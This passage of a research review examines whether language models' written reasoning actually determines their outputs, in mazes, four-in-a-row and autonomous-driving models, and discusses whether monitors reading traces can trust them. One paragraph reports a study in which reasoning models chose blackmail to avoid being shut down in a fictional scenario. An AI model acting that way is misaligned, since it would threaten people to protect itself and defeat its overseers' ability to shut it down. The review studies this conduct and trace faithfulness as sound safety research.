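| Searchformer-style, swapped logs | 89.1%, 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

Every model found more routes, but the effect on the traces varied. For the Searchformer-style model with correct logs, the whole improvement came from routes that followed invalid traces. Multiplying the two columns shows that correct routes after a valid trace fell from 46% of all mazes to 39%, while correct routes after an invalid trace rose from 11% to 50%. Halfway through the training, both had increased, to 54% and 29%, so the decline in correct routes after valid traces came in the second half.

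The difference between the Wilson and Searchformer-style models may come from their starting points. GRPO can only reinforce responses a model already produces, and before GRPO, the Searchformer-style model produced far more correct routes after invalid traces than the Wilson model did.

An invalid trace after GRPO may still reflect an equally good search. Across all five maze types, the share of the Searchformer-style model's responses whose first error was closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%, while attempts to explore a wall became rarer. A model that had learned to omit some "create" lines would produce this pattern and could still use its log to reach the goal. The published counts can't distinguish such shortcuts from a search that had stopped making sense.

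Outcome rewards also made up for bad training traces in school maths. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on worked solutions with inserted errors. They tried 361 combinations of error type, position and frequency, including some with correct reasoning and a wrong answer. As the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, accuracy rose to about 60% at every level of corruption, much the same as for a model first trained on correct solutions.

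Misra and colleagues then replaced the solutions with eight three-line examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO, this model reached 69.3%, while a model trained with GRPO alone reached 35.0%. They conclude that a model learns the form of an answer from the examples and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that a fixed format helps in itself, at least when a model can already do some arithmetic, but they tested only one small model on one set of problems.

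### Rewarding reasoning that helps another model

A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the trace produced that answer or merely came before it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes TraceLift, a reward that depends partly on how well another model answers using the trace. One model writes only the reasoning. A second model, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the answer. The executor's parameters stay fixed, so any improvement in its answers has to come from better reasoning.

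During training, the executor attempts each problem three times with the reasoning and three times without it. The difference between the two success rates is the uplift, u. A separate model gives the reasoning a quality score s between 0 and 1. That model learned from 6,000 problems, each with one good trace and several versions containing deliberate errors. The full reward is

R = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × s × u,

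where V is 1 if the executor's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose the executor succeeds in all three attempts with the reasoning and in one without it, and the quality score is 0.9. The reward is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.80. If the executor succeeds every time without the reasoning too, the uplift is zero and the reward drops to 0.5.

The researchers compared this with a reward based only on the executor's success. Each figure below is an average over four sets of test problems.

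| Model | Code, success only | Code, TraceLift | Maths, success only | Maths, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. Using one or five attempts instead of three lowered Qwen2.5-7B's code score by one to two points, so the size of the benefit depends on the settings and perhaps on luck. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains, since Qwen2.5-7B's traces were shorter with TraceLift, averaging 136 tokens compared with 166 for the simpler reward.

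The uplift seems to be the essential part. When the researchers kept the quality score but removed the uplift, Qwen2.5-7B's code score fell to 51.6%, slightly below the result for rewarding success alone. Reasoning that received high quality scores evidently didn't always help the executor.

Separating the models also removes one way that irrelevant text can help, because the executor receives only the words and can't use any hidden computation the first model did while writing them. The executor could still use the words as filler for its own computation, and that would count as uplift in the comparison with no reasoning. A comparison with irrelevant text of the same length would be stricter.

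Han and colleagues tested code and maths but no planning problems. On mazes, a checker could replace the learned quality score and catch false steps, even those that helped the executor. Explanations of driving decisions are harder to check, and researchers have instead rewarded consistency between the explanation and the action.

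## A board game where models write deep lookahead but choose by the next move

The small maze models wrote their searches as logs that a program could check. Large reasoning models write in ordinary language, but their traces often read like searches, with passages such as "if I play here, they must block there". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether such passages affect the move a model makes. They concluded that models choose moves on their immediate merits and make almost no use of the lookahead they write.

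### The game and the tournament

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns putting a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board. The first to get four pieces in a line, in any direction, wins. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used the game to study how people plan in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so thinking ahead helps, but its rules are simple enough for researchers to model a player's choices mathematically.

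Chen and colleagues ran a tournament of 1,404 games between 27 language models, with four games for each pair. On every turn, the prompt gave the rules and the current board as text, where "3W5" stands for a row with three empty squares, a white piece and five more empty squares. The model could reason freely before naming its move. The researchers could read the full reasoning of 14 models, a total of 9,696 traces.

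### From a trace to a search tree

A search tree records the moves a player considers. The first level holds the candidate moves, the second the opponent's replies to each, the third the player's answers to those replies, and so on. Each level is one ply, a single move by one player. The breadth of the tree is the number of candidate moves, and its depth is the number of plies.

Suppose a model has pieces at (1,5) and (1,6), where the numbers give the row and column counted from zero. It writes, "I could play (1,4). They can block at (1,7), but then I complete the row at (1,3). Or I could play (2,2)." The tree has one branch that runs from (1,4) through (1,7) to (1,3) and another that contains only (2,2). Its breadth is two and its depth is three.

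Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 read each trace and write out its tree. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had also used a language model to turn reasoning into trees, for tasks such as mathematics. A simpler program can't pick out the moves a model is considering, because models also name squares when they describe the board. A program that collected every pair of coordinates found 18.1 per trace, while a person reading the same traces counted only 6.3 such moves.

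To check the judge, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand, ten from each model. The researchers scored the match as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (moves in the larger tree).

If the judge had missed the final move in the example, the score would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average score was 0.956. The judge got the depth right in 98.6% of the traces and the whole tree right in 75.0%, and the typical faulty tree was off by one move. It found 97% of the candidate moves but only 84% of the moves at the fourth ply. It also added some deep moves that the person had not found, so its total for the third ply and beyond (158) was close to the person's (164).

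### Minimax and its rivals

To choose a move from a tree, a player needs some way to value the positions in it. Chen and colleagues adapted a heuristic function h from research on human players. It scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, such as unfinished lines, and multiplying each count by a weight. A high score means the position favors the player whose move the researchers want to predict.

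Minimax combines these scores on the assumption that each player will choose what is best for them. It starts at the ends of the tree and works back. A position gets the highest value among its continuations when it is the player's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

In a constructed example, move A immediately scores 3, but the opponent's two possible replies lead to positions worth −4 and 1. Move B immediately scores 2, and the replies to it lead to positions worth 1 and 2. By minimax, A is worth −4 and B is worth 1, so the player should choose B.

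The researchers compared four rules for predicting a language model's move. The full-tree rule applies minimax to everything in the written tree. The myopic rule uses only the score straight after each candidate move, so it prefers A, by 3 to 2. The discounted rule mixes the two:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (best continuation for whoever is to move),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the deeper moves count. In the example, this gives

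V(A) = 3(1 − γ) − 4γ = 3 − 7γ and V(B) = 2(1 − γ) + γ = 2 − γ.

The discounted rule prefers A if 3 − 7γ is greater than 2 − γ, which means that γ is below 1/6.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −4 | 1 | B |
| Myopic | 3 | 2 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | B |

The no-tree rule scores every legal move on the board without using the trace. If a third move scored 4 but the model never wrote about it, the no-tree rule would rank that move highest, while the other three rules would exclude it. Comparing the no-tree and myopic rules therefore shows whether the written list of candidates helps predict the model's move.

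Each rule assigns a probability to every possible move. The probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the move's value, so in the example the myopic rule gives A a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%, and the full-tree rule gives it 0.7%. The researchers fitted the pattern weights separately for each rule and each language model, choosing the weights that made the model's actual moves most probable. They then compared how well the rules fitted.

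### Which rule predicted the moves

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough usable traces. Llama-3.3-70B had fewer than 20. Only the myopic rule predicted the right move on 1,236 turns, while only the full-tree rule did on 512. When the researchers fitted the discounted rule, γ was near zero for every model.

All the rules that used the tree beat the no-tree rule, so the traces contained information about the coming move. The list of candidate moves helped most with models that considered only a few. For those models, much of the decision was which moves to consider, and a trace that opens with "I could play (1,4)" may not explain why the model considered that square.

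Models that considered more candidate moves won more of their games, while the depth of a model's trees did not predict how often it won. This is modest evidence that breadth itself helps, because there were only 14 models and stronger models may tend to list more moves.

The researchers checked the fitting in two ways. First, they simulated players that followed either the myopic or the full-tree rule exactly, and the fitting procedure identified the right rule in both cases for 12 of the 13 models. Second, they replaced the patterns borrowed from the human study with a general set that counts every mixture of pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic rule again fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models.

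With the general patterns, however, γ was no longer zero for three of the models: 0.21 and 0.44 for two settings of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Chen and colleagues describe these weights as small, but all three are above the 1/6 at which the preferred move changes in the example. At 0.44, the opponent's reply counts for almost as much as the immediate position. For these models, the evidence that deeper moves have no influence depends partly on the choice of patterns.

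The word "myopic" also understates what a player following this rule can do. In the earlier example, playing (1,4) makes three in a row with both ends open, and the opponent can block only one end. A player who gives that pattern a high score will choose the winning move without calculating the block and the reply. The general set of patterns also includes lines in which the opponent has three pieces and needs one more, so a player can avoid an immediate loss without any search.

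### How selective lookahead could resemble a myopic choice

The written trees are very incomplete, which makes the full-tree rule a questionable test. The 140 traces that a person annotated contain 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies to them. At least three quarters of the candidates therefore have no written reply, and the full-tree rule has to value those by their immediate score.

The full-tree rule could penalise the moves that a model examines most closely. Suppose move C scores 3 and the model writes one reply, which leaves a position worth 1. Move D scores 2 and the model writes no reply to it. The full-tree rule values C at 1 and D at 2, so it predicts D. But a sensible player might check its favourite move, find that the best reply does little damage, and play C. The myopic rule would then predict the move better than the full-tree rule, even though the player used lookahead.

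The simulated players don't settle whether the models used lookahead only to check that their favourite move didn't lose, because each player followed one of the two rules exactly and none made this check. Fitting a rule that rejects a candidate move only if its written replies lead to a loss could test the idea. The existing fits show that the models did not apply minimax to their written trees, but they don't show that the models ignored their lookahead.

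### The comparison with human players

The trees in the models' traces averaged 1.78 plies deep, so a typical trace did not go beyond the opponent's first reply. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of four to six for people. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models search less deeply than people, and that human expertise depends on deep search but the models' performance does not.

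The two depths come from different kinds of evidence. Van Opheusden's group fitted a search program to people's moves and took the length of the best line in the program's tree as the planning depth. They did not ask people to write down their reasoning. The fitted program also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked, which supports the idea that people search in a similar way.

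The group was cautious about the estimated depth, which was higher than the players' own accounts and earlier estimates suggested. The program often kept searching after its choice had settled, and when the group made it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell. They also noted that the later moves in a line are planned more loosely than the first few. A fairer comparison would fit the same search program to the moves of both people and language models, without using the traces.

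Practice matters too. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* notes that the human estimates come from people who had played for hours, and it contrasts a model of these experts with a model of people new to a game. In a learning experiment by van Opheusden's group, 30 people improved over five sessions by about 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. The group attributed about 36 points of this gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

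### Deleting parts of the trace

The fitted rules show only which parts of a trace correlate with the move. To find out which parts affect it, Chen and colleagues deleted text from the traces of three reasoning models and had the models choose again.

Another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph as describing the board, analysing a particular candidate move, comparing candidates or announcing the decision. It also listed every future move in the paragraph with its ply. In a check on 150 paragraphs, it always agreed with a person about which ones announced the decision. It found 98.2% of the moves that the person marked and gave 97.2% of those the same ply.

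The researchers always removed the announced decision so the model could not copy it. They put the edited trace back as if the model had just written it, and marked the reasoning as finished. They allowed at most 64 tokens for the answer, so the model could not write the missing analysis again. The table gives the results for one of the three models, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking.

| Text missing from the trace | Turns on which the move changed |
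|---|---|
| The decision | 2.1% |
| The decision and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2% |
| The decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% |
| The same, but with the shallow paragraphs restored | 4.1% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs restored as well | 3.7% |

For the other two models, deleting all the analysis of the chosen move changed the move on 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. Restoring only the shallow paragraphs, which mention the model's own candidate moves and no later ones, cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5% for all three models. Restoring deeper paragraphs made almost no further difference.

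The models used what they had written about the chosen move, because deleting an equally prominent passage about another move had almost no effect. But they did not always need it. Qwen kept its move on 68% of turns even without any of its analysis of that move. On some of those turns, the choice was probably obvious from the board, such as when the opponent was about to complete a line. The trace also still contained the paragraphs describing threats.

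A trace can therefore affect the move and still mislead a reader about the reason for it. Someone who reads "they can block at (1,7), but then I complete the row at (1,3)" will assume that the model chose (1,4) because of that sequence. If the move stays the same when that sentence is removed, and changes only when the opening mention of (1,4) is removed too, the choice did not depend on the sentence. On this evidence, the candidate moves and the remarks about their immediate merits are closer to faithful reasoning than the lookahead is.

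In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a similar split within the traces of four reasoning models, which were given a fictional scenario where they could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether a model chose blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences were largely post-hoc rationalisation.

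### What the deletions could have missed

The restored paragraphs may have carried the results of the deeper ones. Suppose the model writes three paragraphs:

1. "I could play (1,4)."
2. "They can block at (1,7), but then I complete the row at (1,3)."
3. "So (1,4) looks very strong."

The third paragraph mentions only the model's own next move, so by the researchers' rule it counts as shallow. With paragraphs 1 and 3 restored, the model would probably play (1,4) again, and the experiment would show no effect from paragraph 2. But the model may have written paragraph 3 because of paragraph 2. The test can measure what the deep text adds once its conclusion is written, but not how much the deep text shaped that conclusion.

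Merely mentioning (1,4) might be enough to make the model choose it. Deleting every passage about (1,4) removes the move from the list of options, and restoring "I could play (1,4)" puts it back. If the model has judged the other candidates to be poor, it may return to (1,4) regardless of how the restored text evaluates the move. Researchers could test whether the mention or the evaluation matters by restoring the mention without the verdict, or by keeping the move's name and changing the analysis of it, as other experimenters have done by inserting false steps.

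Another remedy is to delete a paragraph and have the model rewrite the rest of the trace. Macar and colleagues use this method, called resampling, because reasoning models often restate an idea after it is removed. They resample until the idea no longer reappears, then measure how the decision changes. In four-in-a-row, this would show whether the model would still call the move strong if it had never written the deep line.

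Resampling also addresses the concern that edited traces are unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues found that inserting sentences from elsewhere into a trace hardly changed the model's decisions, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced in that context changed them much more. Unnatural edits can therefore make a piece of reasoning seem less important than it is. Those experiments added text rather than deleting it, so they are only indirect evidence about Chen's results.

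Chen's models probably did not notice the deletions. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four open models on science, general knowledge and maths questions and asked them whether anyone had changed it. Even when warned of possible changes, the models did only slightly better than chance overall. On two of the three sets of questions, most of them could not reliably tell when the second half of the reasoning was missing. These results make it less likely that Chen's models changed their moves because they suspected tampering, though a model may still behave differently because of an edit it fails to report.

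### Whether ignoring one's own lookahead is a mistake

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write lookahead without using it. Transformers may be bad at carrying values back through a tree when the relevant moves are scattered over a long text. Models may have learned to respond to striking threats instead of comparing final positions. The lookahead may also be so unreliable that ignoring it is sensible.

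The last explanation is somewhat plausible, because errors can build up along a line of play as they can in a tall block tower or a long search log. A player who often misjudges the board should therefore give distant moves less weight than nearby ones.

The discounted rule helps show how much a player would have to distrust its lookahead to choose by the next move. Suppose a player believes that its lookahead is right with probability γ and otherwise worthless, leaving it only the immediate score h. Its expected value for a move one reply deep is (1 − γ) × h + γ × (value after the reply), which is the discounted rule. In the example with moves A and B, this player should choose A only if it expects its lookahead to be right less than one time in six. A γ near zero would mean that the player expects to learn almost nothing from considering even the opponent's first reply. Ordinary mistakes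 in reading the board seem unlikely to justify that much distrust, at least in models that play the game competently.

A program could replay every written line on the real board and separate the accurate lines from the faulty ones. If models gave more weight to the accurate lines, they would seem to be discounting lookahead selectively and usefully. If they ignored both kinds equally, they would be wasting good information. This matters for training because Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models for using deep lookahead, which could make a model play worse if the lookahead is mostly wrong.

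Some evidence from tic-tac-toe suggests that small models can read a board badly. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best move, using GRPO with rewards for correct moves and the right format. In one trace in the appendix, a model looks ahead and misdescribes the board but still chooses an optimal move. The best model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in text characters instead of described in words.

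Nagar and Tan also tested whether the models' moves showed signs of search. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board does not change which moves are best, so a player that searches the game properly should make matching moves on matching boards. Their models did so only about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on some version of the board. This is weaker evidence against search than it may seem, because many positions have several equally good moves, and a perfect player that broke ties at random could also fail to match on those. The models' internal activity represented whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, but only weakly represented threats to block or exploit.

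Both studies cover simple games on small boards, and neither shows that models ignore lookahead in chess, route planning or everyday tasks. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* covers a wider range of tasks and also reports a "myopic horizon". It probed models' internal activity for information about later reasoning and found that models mostly worked from one step to the next. This result concerns how far ahead a model plans its own text, so it is consistent with Chen's account but doesn't confirm that models fail to use the lookahead they write.

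Chen's experiments also cannot rule out lookahead that never appears in the trace. A model might work out the opponent's best reply internally while judging a candidate move, then write a deeper analysis that doesn't affect its choice. Deleting the deeper analysis would not change its moves, and a fit that used only the written tree would miss the internal search. GPT-6 Astra scores high on chess puzzles without written reasoning, so hidden lookahead is a realistic possibility for newer models.

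### Models whose full reasoning outsiders cannot read

The study's conclusions about reasoning cover only about half the tournament's players. The other 13 included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose developers did not release full traces. Chen and colleagues could record those models' moves but couldn't extract their trees or delete parts of their reasoning.

OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning traces since it released o1, its first reasoning model, announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Willison, a software developer, quotes the company's reasons in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. They included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI also did not want to show users a chain of thought that it had not trained to follow its policies. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean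 that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their models on its traces, and objected that hiding them made the models harder to interpret.

Anthropic has become less open about its models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse while keeping the benefits of the reasoning. Its documentation now states that what users see is "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models omit even the summary by default.

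A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full trace in this kind of research. It may leave out rejected moves, which would make the search look narrower, or reduce a long line of play to one sentence, which would make it look shallower. The deletion test also requires researchers to put an edited trace back into the model. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to software developers in encrypted form, and Napa and colleagues had to leave out the leading commercial models because their interfaces do not accept reasoning supplied by the user. Only the companies that develop those models, or researchers they give special access, can run the experiment on them.

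## Driving models and the explanations they give

Several driving models that explain their actions are openly available, so outside researchers can read, edit and delete everything those models write. A mismatch between a model's explanation and its plan matters more in driving than in a board game, because someone who reads "slowing for the pedestrian ahead" may trust the car for a reason that had nothing to do with its braking.

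### From camera images to a trajectory

A vision-language driving model is a language model that also takes images as input. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DriveMind to train and test such models in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. Each sample contains pictures from eight cameras and a text prompt with the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a point further along its route. The model first writes an explanation that covers lanes, traffic lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, and ends with a driving decision. It then writes a trajectory listing the car's position and velocity every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds.

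In one sample, the car is moving through a hotel pick-up area at 3.7 metres per second. The explanation describes a clear path and recommends a gentle left curve while slowing towards the speed limit. The velocities in the prompt already show the curve, because the car has been turning left at nearly 7 degrees per second. If it kept its speed and rate of turn, it would end up about 11.0 metres ahead and 1.7 metres to the left. The human driver ended up 9.8 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the left. This calculation uses neither the cameras nor the explanation, and it comes within about 1.2 metres of the driver's position.

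### Training with parts of the input removed

The DriveMind dataset has about 50,000 samples from real driving logs, covering 61 kinds of driving scene. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several versions of the dataset, each with different parts removed. They tested the models on 200 scenes from each of 14 types.

The open-loop score compares the planned trajectory with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the model drives in a simulation in which other road users don't react to it, and loses points for collisions, slow progress and rough driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the ones given here are for three-second plans.

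| Images | Explanations | Motion and route data | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Yes | No | All | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No | No | All | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No past motion | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Route only | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model given neither images nor explanations did as well as the full model. The result was similar with a different base model, LLaVA-1.6, and in the hardest scenes, such as turns and lane changes. Even in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, this model had an open-loop score of 90.8, compared with 90.1 for the full model. It had no image of the pedestrian, but the car's recent motion presumably showed that the car was waiting.

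So the explanations weren't useful on this test, but that result reflects the test as much as the models, because a car can usually continue as it is for three seconds. The open-loop score is also lenient, since a scene passes the distance checks if its errors stay below 8 metres. Song and colleagues accept that the high scores partly reflect a weak evaluation.

The table also lacks an important comparison, because Song and colleagues didn't train a version of Qwen with images alone. An explanation might help when a model has no motion or route data and has to rely on images. The nearest substitute is Omnidrive, a different model that writes no explanation before its plan. Without motion and route data, it scored 57.3 and 79.7, slightly better than the model that wrote an explanation.

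Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which had helped the maze solvers find more routes, didn't improve the full model. It scored 92.3 and 91.7 afterwards.

These comparisons involve separately trained models, so they can't show whether any one model uses what it writes. To test this, Song and colleagues took the full model's explanations and replaced the driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores were nearly the same, at 92.4 and 92.2. Based on this result, they proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the explanation is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. The swap is good evidence for the hypothesis in this model. However, average scores could hide changes in individual trajectories, and the swap left the rest of each explanation unchanged.

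### Attention and false motion data

Song and colleagues also examined attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight and mixes their internal representations in those proportions. In the version trained with GRPO, the researchers added up the weights from the trajectory tokens to each part of the preceding text.

| Source | Shallow layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
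|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Motion and route data | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Explanation | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |

The researchers concluded that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected". The figures don't fit that description well, since the explanation received more attention than the motion data in two of the three layers and almost a fifth of the total attention in the last layer.

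Attention weights couldn't settle the question even if the figures were more lopsided. A weight measures how much of a token's representation enters the mix, but later computation may ignore it. A word in the explanation may also have absorbed the car's speed or information from the images in an earlier layer, so attention to that word could deliver either. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) prefer to alter the input and observe the output because strong attention to a pedestrian doesn't prove that the model reasons about the pedestrian.

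Song and colleagues also ran a test of that kind. They added a false sideways velocity to the prompt, left the images unchanged and measured how far the end of the trajectory moved. The score is this distance divided by δ × v × T, where v is the car's speed, T is the plan's duration and δ is the false velocity as a fraction of v. At 10 metres per second with δ = 0.1, a car that kept the false velocity for three seconds would drift 3 metres, which gives a score of 1.

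The model scored 1.00 at δ = 0.02 and 2.17 at δ = 0.1, where its endpoint moved by 5.9 metres on average. It exaggerated the drift, perhaps because it treated a small sideways velocity as the start of a turn. GPT-4o, which had no special training on driving, scored 1.35 at δ = 0.1.

In another version, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so a drift to the left became one to the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but in every sample they inspected, the explanation still justified the original direction.

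A planner should normally trust its own speed readings, so sensitivity to them isn't necessarily a fault. The contradiction is stronger evidence of a mismatch, because an explanation for turning left can't have determined a right turn. Rewarding better descriptions didn't help much. When Song and colleagues gave the model extra reward for mentioning the relevant lights, signs and road users, it learned to mention more than 70% of them, but its endpoint still moved by 5.8 metres at δ = 0.1.

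### Explanations written after the fact

The explanations in DriveMind's training data were post-hoc rationalisations. GPT-4.1 wrote them after seeing the trajectory that the human driver went on to take, so they could not have influenced the driver. The model was instructed to keep a "predictive" tone and not to reveal that it had seen the trajectory.

The models learned from examples in which the explanation played no part in producing the trajectory, so it isn't surprising that they learned to produce the two separately. This limits what the study can show about driving models in general. Models trained on reasons that drivers gave before they acted might behave differently.

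The result is also more striking in one respect because GPT-4.1 had the answer when it wrote the explanations. They therefore contained hints about the trajectory, such as an upcoming left curve or a gradual drop in speed, and a model learning to predict the trajectory could have used them to lower its error. The model apparently learned to rely on the motion data instead, probably because "a gentle left curve" is vague and the past velocities are exact to the centimetre per second.

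Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of the samples and sent back only two. But they judged whether each explanation was accurate, logical and consistent with the trajectory, and a good rationalisation meets all three criteria.

### Editing the explanations of other models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models built by other groups. A vision-language-action model turns images and text into actions, here a trajectory. The researchers edited each model's explanation, had the model plan again and measured the average distance between the old and new trajectories. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning, to avoid mistaking sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to meaning. For comparison, they also measured the change from blanking the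 cameras. The table gives the changes in metres.

| Model | Explanation deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the explanation changed AutoVLA's and ORION's plans more than altering its meaning did. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, planned almost the same trajectory without its explanation, but a wrong decision in the text moved the trajectory about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. It can evidently plan without an explanation, yet it partly follows one that conflicts with what it would otherwise do.

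According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning may have made the trajectory depend more on the text, though one pair of models is weak evidence for this. GRPO didn't seem to have that effect on the DriveMind models.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that contradictory explanations left Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory unchanged, but they tested only one scene. Manalu's averages deserve more weight because they come from 349 driving events. Chembu and colleagues also report that, across 13 models, skill at answering questions about causes in a scene was uncorrelated with trajectory error (r = −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. The correlation also doesn't show whether any model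 uses its own explanation, because it only compares models with each other.

Manalu and colleagues then edited the images, erasing the object that a model had named as the reason for its manoeuvre. The new explanations stopped mentioning the erased object, which suggests that the models base their descriptions on what the cameras show. But the new trajectories didn't always match the new explanations.

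They also compared stated directions with actual ones. When AutoVLA wrote that it would move left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. This test may understate how often Alpamayo's explanations match its plans, because they often describe a "nudge" of perhaps a metre within the lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started.

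### Do the explanations match the scene?

Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 driving clips and compared its explanations with labels of the objects around the car. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, the average of two scores: 35.3% for naming the right objects and 49.6% for driving as the explanation described.

The object score penalizes short explanations. It divides the number of kinds of object named correctly by the number of kinds either named or relevant. Suppose the relevant kinds are a car ahead, a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement. An explanation that correctly gives only the car ahead as the reason for slowing scores one third. Alpamayo writes a single sentence about the cause of its action, so it will often lose points this way.

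The same applies to the "missed pedestrians" in a third of the runs. The researchers counted pedestrians up to 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. Some of these pedestrians surely mattered, but an explanation that leaves out a pedestrian behind the car isn't necessarily wrong.

More worryingly, when Alpamayo-R1 wrote that it would stop, the trajectory it planned did not end in a stop in 37.9% of cases. In some of these cases, the car may still have been braking when the trajectory ended, because the test counted a stop only if the final speed was below 0.5 metres per second. Nudges and lane-keeping always matched the text, but Manalu and colleagues found Alpamayo-R1's stated direction right only about half the time. The two groups defined a sideways match differently, and such choices can evidently determine the result.

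Finally, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each. The trajectory changed in 97.7% of runs. In 14.3% of runs, it changed while the explanation stayed the same, which a person monitoring the text would miss. In 83.4%, both changed, and the researchers class these cases as faithful. That label is too generous, because the explanation also varied in 88 of the 100 clips when only the random seed was different, so many of the changes in explanation may have been unrelated to the altered images.

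### Five consistency checks

Robotics researchers have mostly treated faithfulness as agreement between words and actions. *Do What You Say* (2025), for instance, defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) that this standard is too weak, because an explanation can agree with the action and still misdescribe the scene or contradict itself.

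The researchers first used 200 driving scenes to compare Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two models' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which model's trajectory was closer to the human driver's. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the explanation had also improved. But trajectories also improved where both explanations were equally poor, and even where the earlier explanation had been better. Reinforcement learning was therefore evidently improving the driving at least partly in ways that didn't depend on the explanations.

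Foutter and colleagues then split the output into a scene description, a justification, a decision such as "yield, keep lane", and a trajectory. They check five links between these parts:

1. The scene description matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the scene description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The trajectory carries out the decision.
5. The trajectory does what the justification describes.

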